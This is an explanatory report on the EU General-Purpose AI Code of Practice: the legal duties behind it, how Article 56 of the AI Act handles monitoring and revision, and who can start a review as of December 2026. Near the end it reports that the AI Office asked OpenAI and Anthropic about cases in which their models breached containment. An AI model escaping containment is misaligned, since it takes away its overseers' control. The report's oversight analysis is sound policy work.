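# Revising the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as frontier AI changes

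## The Code, its signatories and the models it was written for

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary text that the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), published on 10 July 2025. It describes one way for providers of general-purpose AI models to meet their legal duties under Chapter V of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into many different products. Providers are the companies or bodies that develop these models, or have them developed, and put them on the EU market. Those that do not become signatories to the Code have the same duties and must show in another way that they meet them.

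### What the AI Act requires of providers

Providers of general-purpose AI models have four duties, wherever they are based. The European Commission's web page *Article 53* gives the consolidated legal text as of July 2026. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give separate information to companies that build products on the model, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightsholders' reservations of their works. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. Only the last two duties apply to providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence with its parameters public.

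The Act sets no numerical threshold for what counts as a general-purpose model, so the European Commission set one in its guidelines. According to the Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer) and it can generate language, images or video. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, so most companies that fine-tune a model stay outside Chapter V.

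Providers of models with systemic risk, a much smaller group, have more obligations. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of a model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The Act again uses computing power as a proxy, presuming that a model has such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

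For this group the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, on a website about the AI Act that the nonprofit maintains, lists four additional duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
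- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the hardware it runs on.

The open-source exemption does not apply here.

Article 55 does not list the dangers to test for, specify a minimum set of tests or set a deadline in days for incident reports. A provider and a supervisor could interpret "adequate" or "state of the art" differently, and with fines at stake, both would want to know this in advance. EU product law usually gets such detail from harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Standards take years to write, however, and the duties were due to start in August 2025, so Articles 53 and 55 allow providers to rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists.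 The European Commission (2025) described a code as a temporary tool in its guidelines on general-purpose models.

### Who wrote the Code, and what is in it

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in July 2024. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders' groups and member states contributed over three rounds of consultation, with about 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), from the legal blog Verfassungsblog, notes in its subtitle that the Code came late. Providers had just over three weeks between the release of the final text and the start of their duties.

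The Code has twelve commitments in three chapters. Each commitment is a general undertaking, and the measures under it are the specific actions that carry it out. The Transparency and Copyright chapters have one commitment each and are open to all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter has the other ten and is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

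To meet the Code's transparency commitments, signatories mainly fill in a standard Model Documentation Form, which covers details including the model's architecture and size, the sources of its training data, and the energy and computing power it used. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they keep this documentation for at least ten years and normally answer requests from companies building on the model within 14 days.

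Under the Copyright chapter, signatories that collect training material from the web commit not to bypass paywalls, to exclude sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers, and to obey robots.txt, the file where a website's owner states what automated crawlers may collect. They also take technical steps to keep their models from reproducing protected works, and name a contact point for complaints. The Commission has a separate template for the remaining duty under Article 53, the public summary of training content.

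The Code adds most to the law in its Safety and Security chapter. A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risk across all its models. The company defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one higher than any its models have reached, and describes the protections it would need at each tier. It also estimates when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release.

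The signatory then identifies the risks an individual model might pose and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the analysis from the start. If the risk is acceptable, it may go ahead after sending the AI Office a Model Report that documents this process. It keeps monitoring the model after release. The other commitments cover security against theft of the model, the division of responsibility inside the company, incident reports and record-keeping.

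The chapter replaces some of the law's vague terms with numbers. Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay", for example, and the chapter gives signatories two days to report an incident affecting critical infrastructure. The central question is how much risk is too much, and here the chapter prescribes a procedure but lets each company set its own threshold and requires it to justify the choice. This makes the text more durable than a list of forbidden capabilities would be, but much depends on how well each company's tests work.

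### What a signature brings

To sign the Code, a company completes a form, which someone senior enough to bind the company must sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the full text, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

In return, signatories mainly get a simpler relationship with the supervisor, because the European Commission concentrates on checking whether they do what the Code describes. The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) presented this as greater predictability and a lighter administrative burden. A provider that hasn't signed has to report its own measures and explain why they are good enough. The Commission's questions and answers on signing suggest that such a provider carry out a gap analysis,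 comparing its measures with those in the Code, and warn that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code is therefore a reference point even for companies that haven't signed it, and a change to its wording would matter to them as well.

When setting a fine, the Commission may also treat commitments that a company has carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor, but it does not have to. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law, according to the Code's statement of objectives, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces. A harmonised standard would give companies stronger protection.

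All these benefits depend on an adequacy assessment, the official finding on whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Without it, a code of practice would be a set of expert recommendations on which no provider could safely rely. The Commission issued its opinion on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began. As CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* recounts, the Commission found that the Code "adequately covers" both articles. It noted that the Code had no formal key performance indicators but considered the reporting commitments sufficient for the time being. The AI Board, the body of member-state representatives that advises on applying the Act, made its own assessment and agreed. (Since an amendment of July 2026, European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission makes this finding itself, after taking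 the Board's opinion into account.)

The finding concerned whether the Code's text matched two articles of law. It came before any signatory had applied the Code under the new duties, so it could not be based on experience of whether the measures reduce risk.

### The timetable

The duties, the power to enforce them and the deadline for older models arrive in stages.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
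| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission issues its opinion that the Code is adequate |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must have brought models from before 2 August 2025 into compliance |

The duties were binding during the first year, but the Commission could not punish breaches. It worked with providers during that time and promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require safety measures, order a model's recall from the market and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

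### The models of 2025 and the models of late 2026

In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs gave three examples of the most advanced models on the EU market: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had drafted the chapter on the assumption that the systemic-risk duties would reach only about 5 to 15 providers. They already doubted that the Act's threshold would keep the group that small, since estimates pointed to hundreds of models above 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission, among other things, to update the threshold and consider criteria other than computing power, such as what a model can do.

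Frontier models have advanced well beyond those three. In July 2025, the month the Code was published, the research organisation Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the technology outlet QbitAI (September 2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Epoch AI gave it the highest score yet on an index that combines many benchmarks, five points above GPT-6 Astra, in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026).

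A model can score much higher in mathematics without becoming more dangerous. But the AI Act ties systemic risk to what the most advanced models can do, so when their capabilities change, the range of risks a provider has to look for changes too. A supervisor may also no longer learn much from tests that were demanding in 2025.

The enforcement timetable widens the gap between the Code and the models it was written for, because the first models on which the Commission can enforce these duties were released after the drafters had finished. The three models in the chairs' statement were on the market before 2 August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to fine began in August 2026, starting with newer models.

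## What the AI Act says about monitoring and reviewing codes

The AI Act's rules on keeping the Code current are all in Article 56, most of them in three short paragraphs. They cover four activities that are easy to confuse: signatories report on what they have done, the supervisor monitors and evaluates the results, the Commission assesses whether the Code covers the law's obligations, and somebody reviews and adapts the Code. Some of these duties are much stronger than others.

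In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify parts of the AI Act, replaced paragraph 6 of Article 56. Holistic AI's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* has the current text, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* has the original from 2024.

### Reporting

Under Article 56(5), the AI Office "shall aim to ensure" that participants in a code report to it regularly on how they have carried out their commitments and with what outcomes. This requires the AI Office to try to obtain reports, but it does not require companies to provide them. Signatories report because they promised to in the Code, and providers that never signed have no duty to report under this paragraph.

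The Act doesn't define "regularly", prescribe a form for the reports or require anyone to publish them. Smaller companies may report less, because reporting commitments must reflect differences in size and capacity. Legislators expected reports to measure outcomes against key performance indicators "as appropriate", but the Code has no formal indicators.

Under the Code, the AI Office mainly receives the frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports required by the Safety and Security chapter. Each document covers one company, one model or one event. To learn whether a particular measure works, officials would have to compare documents from many companies, which may be difficult because each signatory defines its own risk tiers. Two companies could test for the same danger and report the results on scales that don't match.

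### Monitoring and evaluation

Article 56(6) is firmer. The Commission and the Board "shall regularly monitor and evaluate" whether participants achieve a code's objectives, and whether codes contribute to the proper application of the Act. There is no "aim to" here, so the Commission could not lawfully decide never to look. But the paragraph sets no interval and no criteria, and nothing has to follow from a bad result. (The review at least every two years is the Commission's own promise and does not come from the Act.)

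Article 56(6) lets the evaluators choose which of the Code's objectives to use, and much depends on that choice. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lists the objectives. The specific ones include guiding providers in demonstrating compliance and ensuring that they comply with their obligations. The overall aim is much broader and includes a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. An evaluation against the specific objectives would mostly establish whether companies were following the rules, and the result could be good even if the measures did little about the risks of newer models. The broad aim is a better standard as frontier AI changes, but it is much harder to apply because the evaluators would need some idea of what would have happened without the Code.

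The Commission must publish its assessment of a code's adequacy, but the paragraph does not require it to publish its evaluation. It could therefore evaluate the Code for years without disclosing its findings.

The drafting is also untidy, because the paragraph states the duty to monitor and evaluate twice. In the first sentence the Commission and the Board share the duty, and in the next the Commission acts alone after considering the Board's opinion. The 2024 text also stated the duty twice, but it named both bodies each time. Probably both take part and the Commission makes the final decision, but the text isn't entirely clear.

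### The adequacy assessment

The Commission must also assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. It does this by comparing the code's text with those articles, without examining signatories' conduct.

The Act sets a stricter test for a separate code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Under the amended Article 50(7), the Commission assesses whether following that code "is adequate to ensure compliance" with the law. The test for the general-purpose AI code is easier to pass in principle, because a code could address every duty in Article 55 with measures too weak to fulfil them. The difference may be small in practice, since the Commission's opinion of August 2025 found that the Code "adequately" covers Articles 53 and 55.

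Article 56(6) uses the word "regularly" for monitoring and evaluating codes, but not for assessing whether they cover the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. One could conclude that the Commission has to assess each text only once. Those articles impose the same duties as in 2025, so a text that covered them then would cover them now.

The case for repeating the adequacy assessment starts from Article 56(2), which lists issues that codes should cover. One of them is identifying "the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level". If a new kind of risk appears, an unchanged code can stop covering this item. The Commission seems to have left itself room to reassess. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Commission's 2025 opinion noted that the Code remained subject to monitoring,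 evaluation and potential adaptation. Allowing reassessment also fits Article 56 as a whole better, because monitoring would have little point if a finding of adequacy could never change. But the Act names no event that would trigger a new assessment and has no procedure for withdrawing an old one.

### Review and adaptation

Only Article 56(8) deals with changing a code's text. Under it, the AI Office "shall" support changes to codes "as appropriate", and its task is to "encourage and facilitate" this work. "Shall" makes this a duty, but "as appropriate" lets the AI Office judge when to act, and "encourage and facilitate" means helping others review and adapt the codes.

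Under the Act, the AI Office is to "encourage and facilitate" the review of codes where appropriate, the same words Article 56(1) uses for drawing them up. The AI Office organised the drafting of the 2025 Code, and independent experts wrote it. The Act doesn't specify who should review the Code, when a review must start or what event would require one. It also doesn't give the AI Office the power to rewrite the Code itself.

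Article 53(6) allows the Commission to amend two annexes of the Act, which list what a provider's documentation must contain, "in light of evolving technological developments". But Article 56(8) grants no equivalent power and doesn't mention technological change.

The AI Act comes closest to setting a standard for the content of a revision in recital 116, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the law that guide its interpretation but are not binding. The recital mentions drawing up, reviewing and adapting codes together. It then says that, to make codes "reflect the state of the art", the AI Office should work with national authorities and could consult civil society and experts, including the Act's Scientific Panel. This second passage is about drawing up a code, but there is little reason to expect less of a new version than of the first.

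*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an early 2025 commentary on the second draft, argued that ambiguities in the Act gave the AI Office substantial discretion, and proposed treating the Code as a living framework. Article 56(8) does give the Office discretion, but mostly over when to bring other people together. The Act doesn't give anyone both the duty and the power to change the Code, which a living framework would need.

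Article 56 also doesn't require any of the four activities to lead to another. If reports show that a measure isn't working, nobody has to start an evaluation. If the Commission and the Board conclude that the Code isn't meeting its objectives, the AI Office still decides whether a review is "appropriate". A well-run supervisor would presumably link these steps anyway.

### What changed in July 2026

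Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every deletion and addition in the Act. In Article 56, only paragraph 6 changed.

| Subject | Article 56(6) in 2024 | Article 56(6) since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and evaluating a code | AI Office and Board | Commission and Board |
| Assessing whether it covers Articles 53 and 55 | AI Office and Board | Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
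| Publishing the adequacy assessment | AI Office and Board | Commission |
| Approving it by implementing act and giving it general validity in the EU | Commission, if it chose | Deleted |

Replacing "AI Office" with "Commission" made almost no legal difference, because the Commission already had the task. Article 3(47) defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and provides that references to it "shall be construed as references to the Commission".

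The Board's role shrank more, from assessing adequacy jointly with the AI Office under the 2024 text to giving an opinion. The Act doesn't define "utmost account", but the phrase doesn't require agreement, so the Commission could depart from the Board's opinion, presumably with an explanation. The Board can still issue opinions on codes on its own initiative under Article 66.

The Commission and the Board assessed the labelling code under the older arrangement. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI generated content* reports that the Commission found the code adequate on 8 July 2026, the date of the amending regulation, and that the Board reached the same conclusion the next day. Under the new wording, the Board would have to give its opinion first for the Commission to take account of it.

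An implementing act is a binding measure in which the Commission sets out in detail how a law applies. The deleted power in Article 56(6) required the examination procedure, in which a committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft act. The amendment therefore reduced national governments' formal influence through both the Board and this committee. It also removed the most cumbersome procedure that a revised code might have had to go through.

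### Why legislators dropped the approval power

The Commission doesn't need an implementing act to approve codes because they have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", according to recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The recital's general argument is that the EU should adopt harmonised conditions for applying certain rules "only where strictly necessary", to make things easier for businesses and public administrations.

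This works as an argument about approval. If following a code doesn't prove that a provider complies with the law, an elaborate approval procedure is hard to justify. But the deleted sentence also allowed the Commission to give a code general validity, and recital 41 doesn't discuss that separately. (What its loss means for signatories is a question for the section on revised texts.)

The recital does help with an older question about what counts as "an approved code of practice". Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider that follows neither such a code nor a harmonised standard must show that it complies in some other adequate way. The Act never defined "approved", and the only procedure it described with that verb was approval by implementing act. One could therefore argue that nobody could rely on the Code until the Commission had adopted such an act. In its guidelines of July 2025,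 the Commission instead took the view that a published finding of adequacy was enough. EU data protection law offers some support for this view, since it treats approving a code of conduct and granting it general validity as separate steps.

The amendment made the text more puzzling, because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still contain the word "approved" but the Act no longer has any approval procedure. Recital 41 clarifies that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate" under Article 56(6). The recital cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2), but the latter is evidently a slip for 55(2), since Article 54 concerns the representatives that non-EU providers must appoint. Replacing "approved" in both articles would have been clearer, but a court would be unlikely to hold that providers can no longer rely on any code.

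Such ambiguities occur throughout the chapter. *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) introduced a scholarly commentary on the chapter. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites the commentary's entry on Article 56, by Grigorov and Stewart, for the point that providers can show compliance in ways other than following a code.

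Gardhouse and colleagues also say, incorrectly, that the Code confers a presumption of conformity. Recital 41 contradicts this, and the 2024 text already reserved the presumption for harmonised standards. The mistake is understandable, because the Commission trusts signatories more and the practical effect can look similar.

### The fallback in Article 56(9)

Article 56(9) gives the Commission its only remaining power under this article to write binding rules. If a code is not finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office "deems it is not adequate" after assessing it under paragraph 6, the Commission may set common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 through an implementing act, with a vote in the member-state committee.

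The mention of the AI Office is left over from before paragraph 6 gave the assessment to the Commission. Article 3(47) treats references to the AI Office as references to the Commission, so the sentence means that the Commission may adopt common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

The date matters more because it may limit when the Commission can use the power. The Code was finished in time and the Commission found it adequate, so the power was not triggered in 2025. The grammar of Article 56(9) suggests that a later finding of inadequacy, say in 2027, could still trigger it. The date belongs to the first condition, about finishing a code, and the second condition begins with a new "if" and has no date. Recital 117 supports the opposite reading, because it places the phrase "by the time this Regulation becomes applicable" before both conditions. This suggests that legislators had in mind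 a fallback for the launch period only.

The article's wording should carry more weight than a recital, so the Commission probably still has the power. Someone could still challenge common rules adopted on this basis, and the 2026 amendment could have removed this doubt but did not. For the labelling code, the new Article 50(7) allows common rules whenever the Commission deems the code inadequate, and sets no date.

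If the power survives, a negative assessment would be a drastic step, poorly suited to routine updating. Providers would lose the text they rely on, and the Commission could replace it with rules that bind everyone.

### Codes and "emerging standards"

Article 56(8) provides for codes to be reviewed "in particular in light of emerging standards", the only reason it names. This is because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers rely on codes "until a harmonised standard is published". Bringing the Code closer to a standard as it takes shape makes sense, since companies that had organised their compliance around the Code might otherwise have to reorganise it when the standard was published.

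Following a harmonised standard would also give providers a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not. The European Commission explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof, so that public authorities have to disprove conformity. For example, if a provider had followed every cybersecurity measure in a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to show that the provider's security still fell short of the law. A provider that has followed the Code's measures can offer its adherence as evidence, but the Commission may find that evidence insufficient. *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* confirms that the presumption is available for general-purpose models. It applies once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, and only to the duties the standard covers.

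Article 53(4) lets providers rely on the Code until a standard is "published", which is most sensibly read as the date the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal. The European standards bodies publish the standard first, and the reference appears only after the Commission has checked the standard against the Act. If reliance on the Code ended when the standards bodies published, providers would lose the Code before the standard gave them any protection. Recital 117 adds that the AI Office should have assessed the standard as suitable.

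A partial standard would raise a similar problem. If the first standard covered only cybersecurity, a literal reading of "a harmonised standard" would end reliance on the whole Code, even for incident reporting, which the standard did not address. It is more reasonable to end reliance on the Code only for the duties the standard covers, since the presumption of conformity has the same limit. The Act has no transition period for either case. A provider that preferred to stay with the Code could probably still present it as an "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission would assess.

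These questions are not urgent, because the standards under way are for high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act that includes certain uses in areas such as education and the courts. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, set up a joint AI committee in June 2021. The Commission has asked them for standards in ten areas, all for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation for national delegations, describes the committee's work in the same terms.

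Even that work is late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced an "exceptional package of measures" to speed it up. The Commission expected the first harmonised standards in 2026, five years after the committee began work, and would still have to check them. The European Parliament and Council of the EU gave the delay as one reason for postponing the main high-risk duties, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The duties for general-purpose models already applied at the time of the postponement, with the Code in place of a standard.

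The Digital Omnibus also requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", but only for the high-risk requirements and their overlap with other product laws, not for general-purpose models. Judging by the pace so far, a harmonised standard for general-purpose models is probably years away.

The one occasion for review that Article 56(8) names, emerging standards, has hardly arisen. But the words "in particular" allow a review for other reasons, and a large change in what models can do is an obvious one. International standards might also count as "emerging", since the Act doesn't define the term and Article 56(1) refers to international approaches. They wouldn't necessarily replace the Code. The Commission looked at ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and found that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management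 system that the Act requires for high-risk systems, so it asked for a new European standard. Until a European standard exists for general-purpose models, Articles 53 and 55 set no date on which providers must stop relying on the Code.

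## Who can start a revision, and by what procedure

Under Article 56(8), only the AI Office, which in law means the Commission, can open an official review of the Code. The AI Board, the scientific panel, the advisory forum, providers, civil society groups and the European Parliament can ask for a review, some with much more weight than others, but none of them can require the AI Office to open one.

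Under EU data protection law, industry associations write their own codes of conduct, and an association that wants to amend its code submits the change to a supervisory authority, which must give an opinion. A group of AI providers could also draft changes to the Code on their own initiative, but the AI Act gives them no procedure for submitting the draft to the Commission and getting an answer.

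### Official bodies that can ask

The AI Board is in the strongest position. Besides its monitoring role under *Article 56*, it can make recommendations on codes of practice on its own initiative. The AI Office could refuse a recommendation to review the Code, but would find it awkward to do so because the Board's opinion will count again when the Commission assesses the revised text. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave the Board a larger role, with a preamble that made the Code "subject to regular review by the AI Office and the Board". The Commission's later promise of reviews mentions only the AI Office.

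The Board endorsed new rules of procedure on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), and will elect its chair for a two-year term. Cyprus and then Ireland chaired its 2026 meetings while each held the six-month presidency of the Council. A longer term might help the Board pursue slow work such as revising the Code.

The scientific panel is a group of independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. Its only formal power to start a procedure is the qualified alert under Article 90, which it can send to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then investigate the model. An alert could expose a gap in the Code, but the procedure it starts concerns one company's model and doesn't lead to a revised Code.

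Panel members can also suggest subjects for the panel's work, so a member could propose the Code itself. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the AI Office invited such suggestions on 23 November 2026. The panel has started with evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The last four match the dangers that the Code's drafters singled out, so the panel's findings should be easy to use in a review, though they may be less likely to reveal a danger that the Code doesn't already name.

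The advisory forum represents a wider range of interests. It advises the Board and the Commission, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 67* sets out the required balance between commercial and non-commercial members. FRA (2026), the EU's fundamental rights agency, is one of five permanent members. The Commission chose the other 174 from more than 700 applications. As ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) points out, no other formal body under the Act has a mandated role for civil society. (ECNL, a nonprofit, has a member on the forum.)

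However, Article 67 provides for the forum to write opinions and recommendations when the Board or the Commission requests them, and does not mention opinions on its own initiative. Members could raise the Code in the forum's required annual report. Otherwise, the topics they advise on depend largely on what the AI Office wants to know. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the AI Office offered members a choice of two topics on 16 November 2026, AI companions and AI agents. Their advice on agents could well be useful in a review, because the drafters suggested in March 2025 that certain models used in agentic systems might need additional measures.

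### Providers, civil society and Parliament

Signatories have no right to demand a review either. They can raise problems in the Signatory Taskforce, where they discuss the Code with the AI Office, and they gain considerable leverage once a review begins, because a new text achieves little if the main companies won't sign it. Providers that never signed can also take part in drafting, since Article 56(3) allows the AI Office to invite "all providers". They have less reason to press for changes, because they can already comply in another way.

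Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain under Article 89, but only about infringements of the Act. A company that found a provider's documentation useless could complain that the provider had broken the Act, but it couldn't use the same procedure to argue that the Code asks for too little documentation.

Article 56(3) says that civil society organisations, academics and independent experts "may support the process" of drawing up a code, so they too depend on the AI Office opening a process. Until then they have to rely on public pressure, which some of them were using in November 2026 to seek other measures. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argued that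 systemic risk had shifted dramatically during the year, and asked for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, more capacity to check companies' claims, and EU support for a new international body. Uuk's summary does not list a revised Code among their demands. One likely reason is that enforcement powers are available now, while a revision would take months and give companies a chance to argue for weaker measures.

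Outsiders can seek a revision indirectly through the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. On 8 October 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy consumption, encouraging the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives for energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The subject overlaps with the Code, whose documentation form covers a model's energy use. But the Ombudswoman can only encourage or recommend, and the Commission decides whether and how to act.

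Article 56 gives Parliament no role in revising the Code. Parliament has more power over other technical changes under the Act, such as those to the computing threshold for systemic risk or the annexes on documentation, which the Commission makes by delegated act. Under Article 97, as amended, a delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. They have no such veto over a new version of the Code. Together they could amend Article 56 itself, as they did in July 2026, but only after a proposal from the Commission.

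Individual members of Parliament have had some informal influence. The chairs met representatives of Parliament while drafting the Code. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, said that he and a colleague had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final draft, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. This is his own account of his success, but it suggests that members would also try to shape a revision.

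### A review at least every two years

The European Commission promises in its questions and answers on the Code that the AI Office "will review the Code at least every two years". It made the same promise to companies considering whether to sign, directly after citing Article 56(8) (European Commission, 2025).

The Commission names three grounds for a formal update:

- technological developments;
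- changes in the risk landscape;
- experience with applying the AI Act's rules.

These are grounds for changing the text, and the AI Office doesn't need any of them to hold a review. The AI Office "will" review the Code but only "may" facilitate an update, so it could meet its commitment by reviewing the Code without changing it.

The grounds are broad enough that the AI Office could justify an update in almost any year. They omit emerging standards (the only reason for review that the Act names) and the "societal changes" listed in the third draft. The Commission added experience with the rules, which appears as a reason in neither the Act nor the draft's preamble. Experience is probably the most useful of the three grounds for improving individual measures, because officials can learn from companies' reports which measures work badly even if the technology hasn't changed.

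The Commission hasn't said when the two years begin. The table gives four possible starting points.

| Starting point | Date | First review due by |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the Code | 10 July 2025 | 10 July 2027 |
| The Commission's opinion that the Code is adequate | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2027 |
| Start of the duties in Articles 53 and 55 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Start of the Commission's enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 |

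Publication is the most natural starting date, because the promise is about the text. One argument for counting from August 2026 instead is that the Commission could learn little about how the rules work before it could enforce them. But the Commission made its promise in 2025 without mentioning enforcement, and counting from August 2026 would put the first review in 2028, three years after the original text. The other three dates fall within about three weeks of each other, so choosing between them makes little difference.

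It matters more whether the AI Office has to start or finish the review by then. "Will review the Code at least every two years" suggests a finished review, but the AI Office could plausibly claim to have kept that promise if it had only just started one in July 2027. The date is also inconvenient for companies, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring their older models into compliance. Some would be finishing that work just as the AI Office decided whether to change the text.

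Missing the date would probably have no legal consequences, since the promise appears only in explanatory material on the Commission's website. The Ombudsman or the Board could criticise the delay.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the Commission has neither announced a review of the Code nor published a procedure for one. The first review is not due until the summer of 2027 at the earliest. In its questions and answers, last updated on 20 July 2026, the Commission says only that the AI Office "may propose a streamlined process for reviews and updates as needed". The recent update is weak evidence that this wording reflects current thinking, because the page still describes the adequacy assessment of August 2025 as a future event and so doesn't seem to have been closely revised.

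The November 2026 meetings are better evidence. The forum, the Board and the panel met within eight days, and the Commission didn't mention a review of the Code in its reports on the three meetings. Officials may be preparing one internally, but if so, they didn't report taking this obvious opportunity to tell all three advisory bodies.

The AI Office did present material that a review would need. It briefed the forum on AI's latest capabilities, AI incidents, industrial uses and the automation of AI research and development, and the Board discussed the same subjects two days later. The first two bear directly on the Commission's grounds for an update, because new capabilities are technological developments and incidents can show that the risk landscape has changed. The Commission has published the headings but no findings, so outsiders can't tell whether its officials think the Code is keeping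 up with AI.

Automated AI research, in which models do part of the work of building their successors, bears on both grounds. The Code's third draft already listed the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk and warned that it could lead to new high-risk models appearing unpredictably, without adequate safeguards. The subject alone is therefore not a reason to revise the Code. A reviewer would have to ask whether measures written when automated research was mostly a prospect are still enough when models do a growing share of the laboratories' research.

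The remaining ground for a revision is experience with the rules, which the AI Office is now gaining. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the Office sent to providers on 24 August 2026. The Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which their models breached containment and what they changed in their risk assessments afterwards. The scientific panel contributed to those questions. The answers could show whether the companies had incidents despite following the Code, which would be a stronger argument for changing it than an incident at a company that had ignored it.

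By the end of 2026, the AI Office could justify an early review on any of its three grounds, and the wording "at least every two years" allows one. It might reasonably prefer to wait for more enforcement experience, because it has had its full powers only since August.

### What the drafters proposed

The Code's drafters had considered how to update it before the Commission made its promise. Their third draft, from March 2025, ended with an appendix that recommended three update mechanisms to the AI Office, but only for the parts of the Code that cover models with systemic risk.

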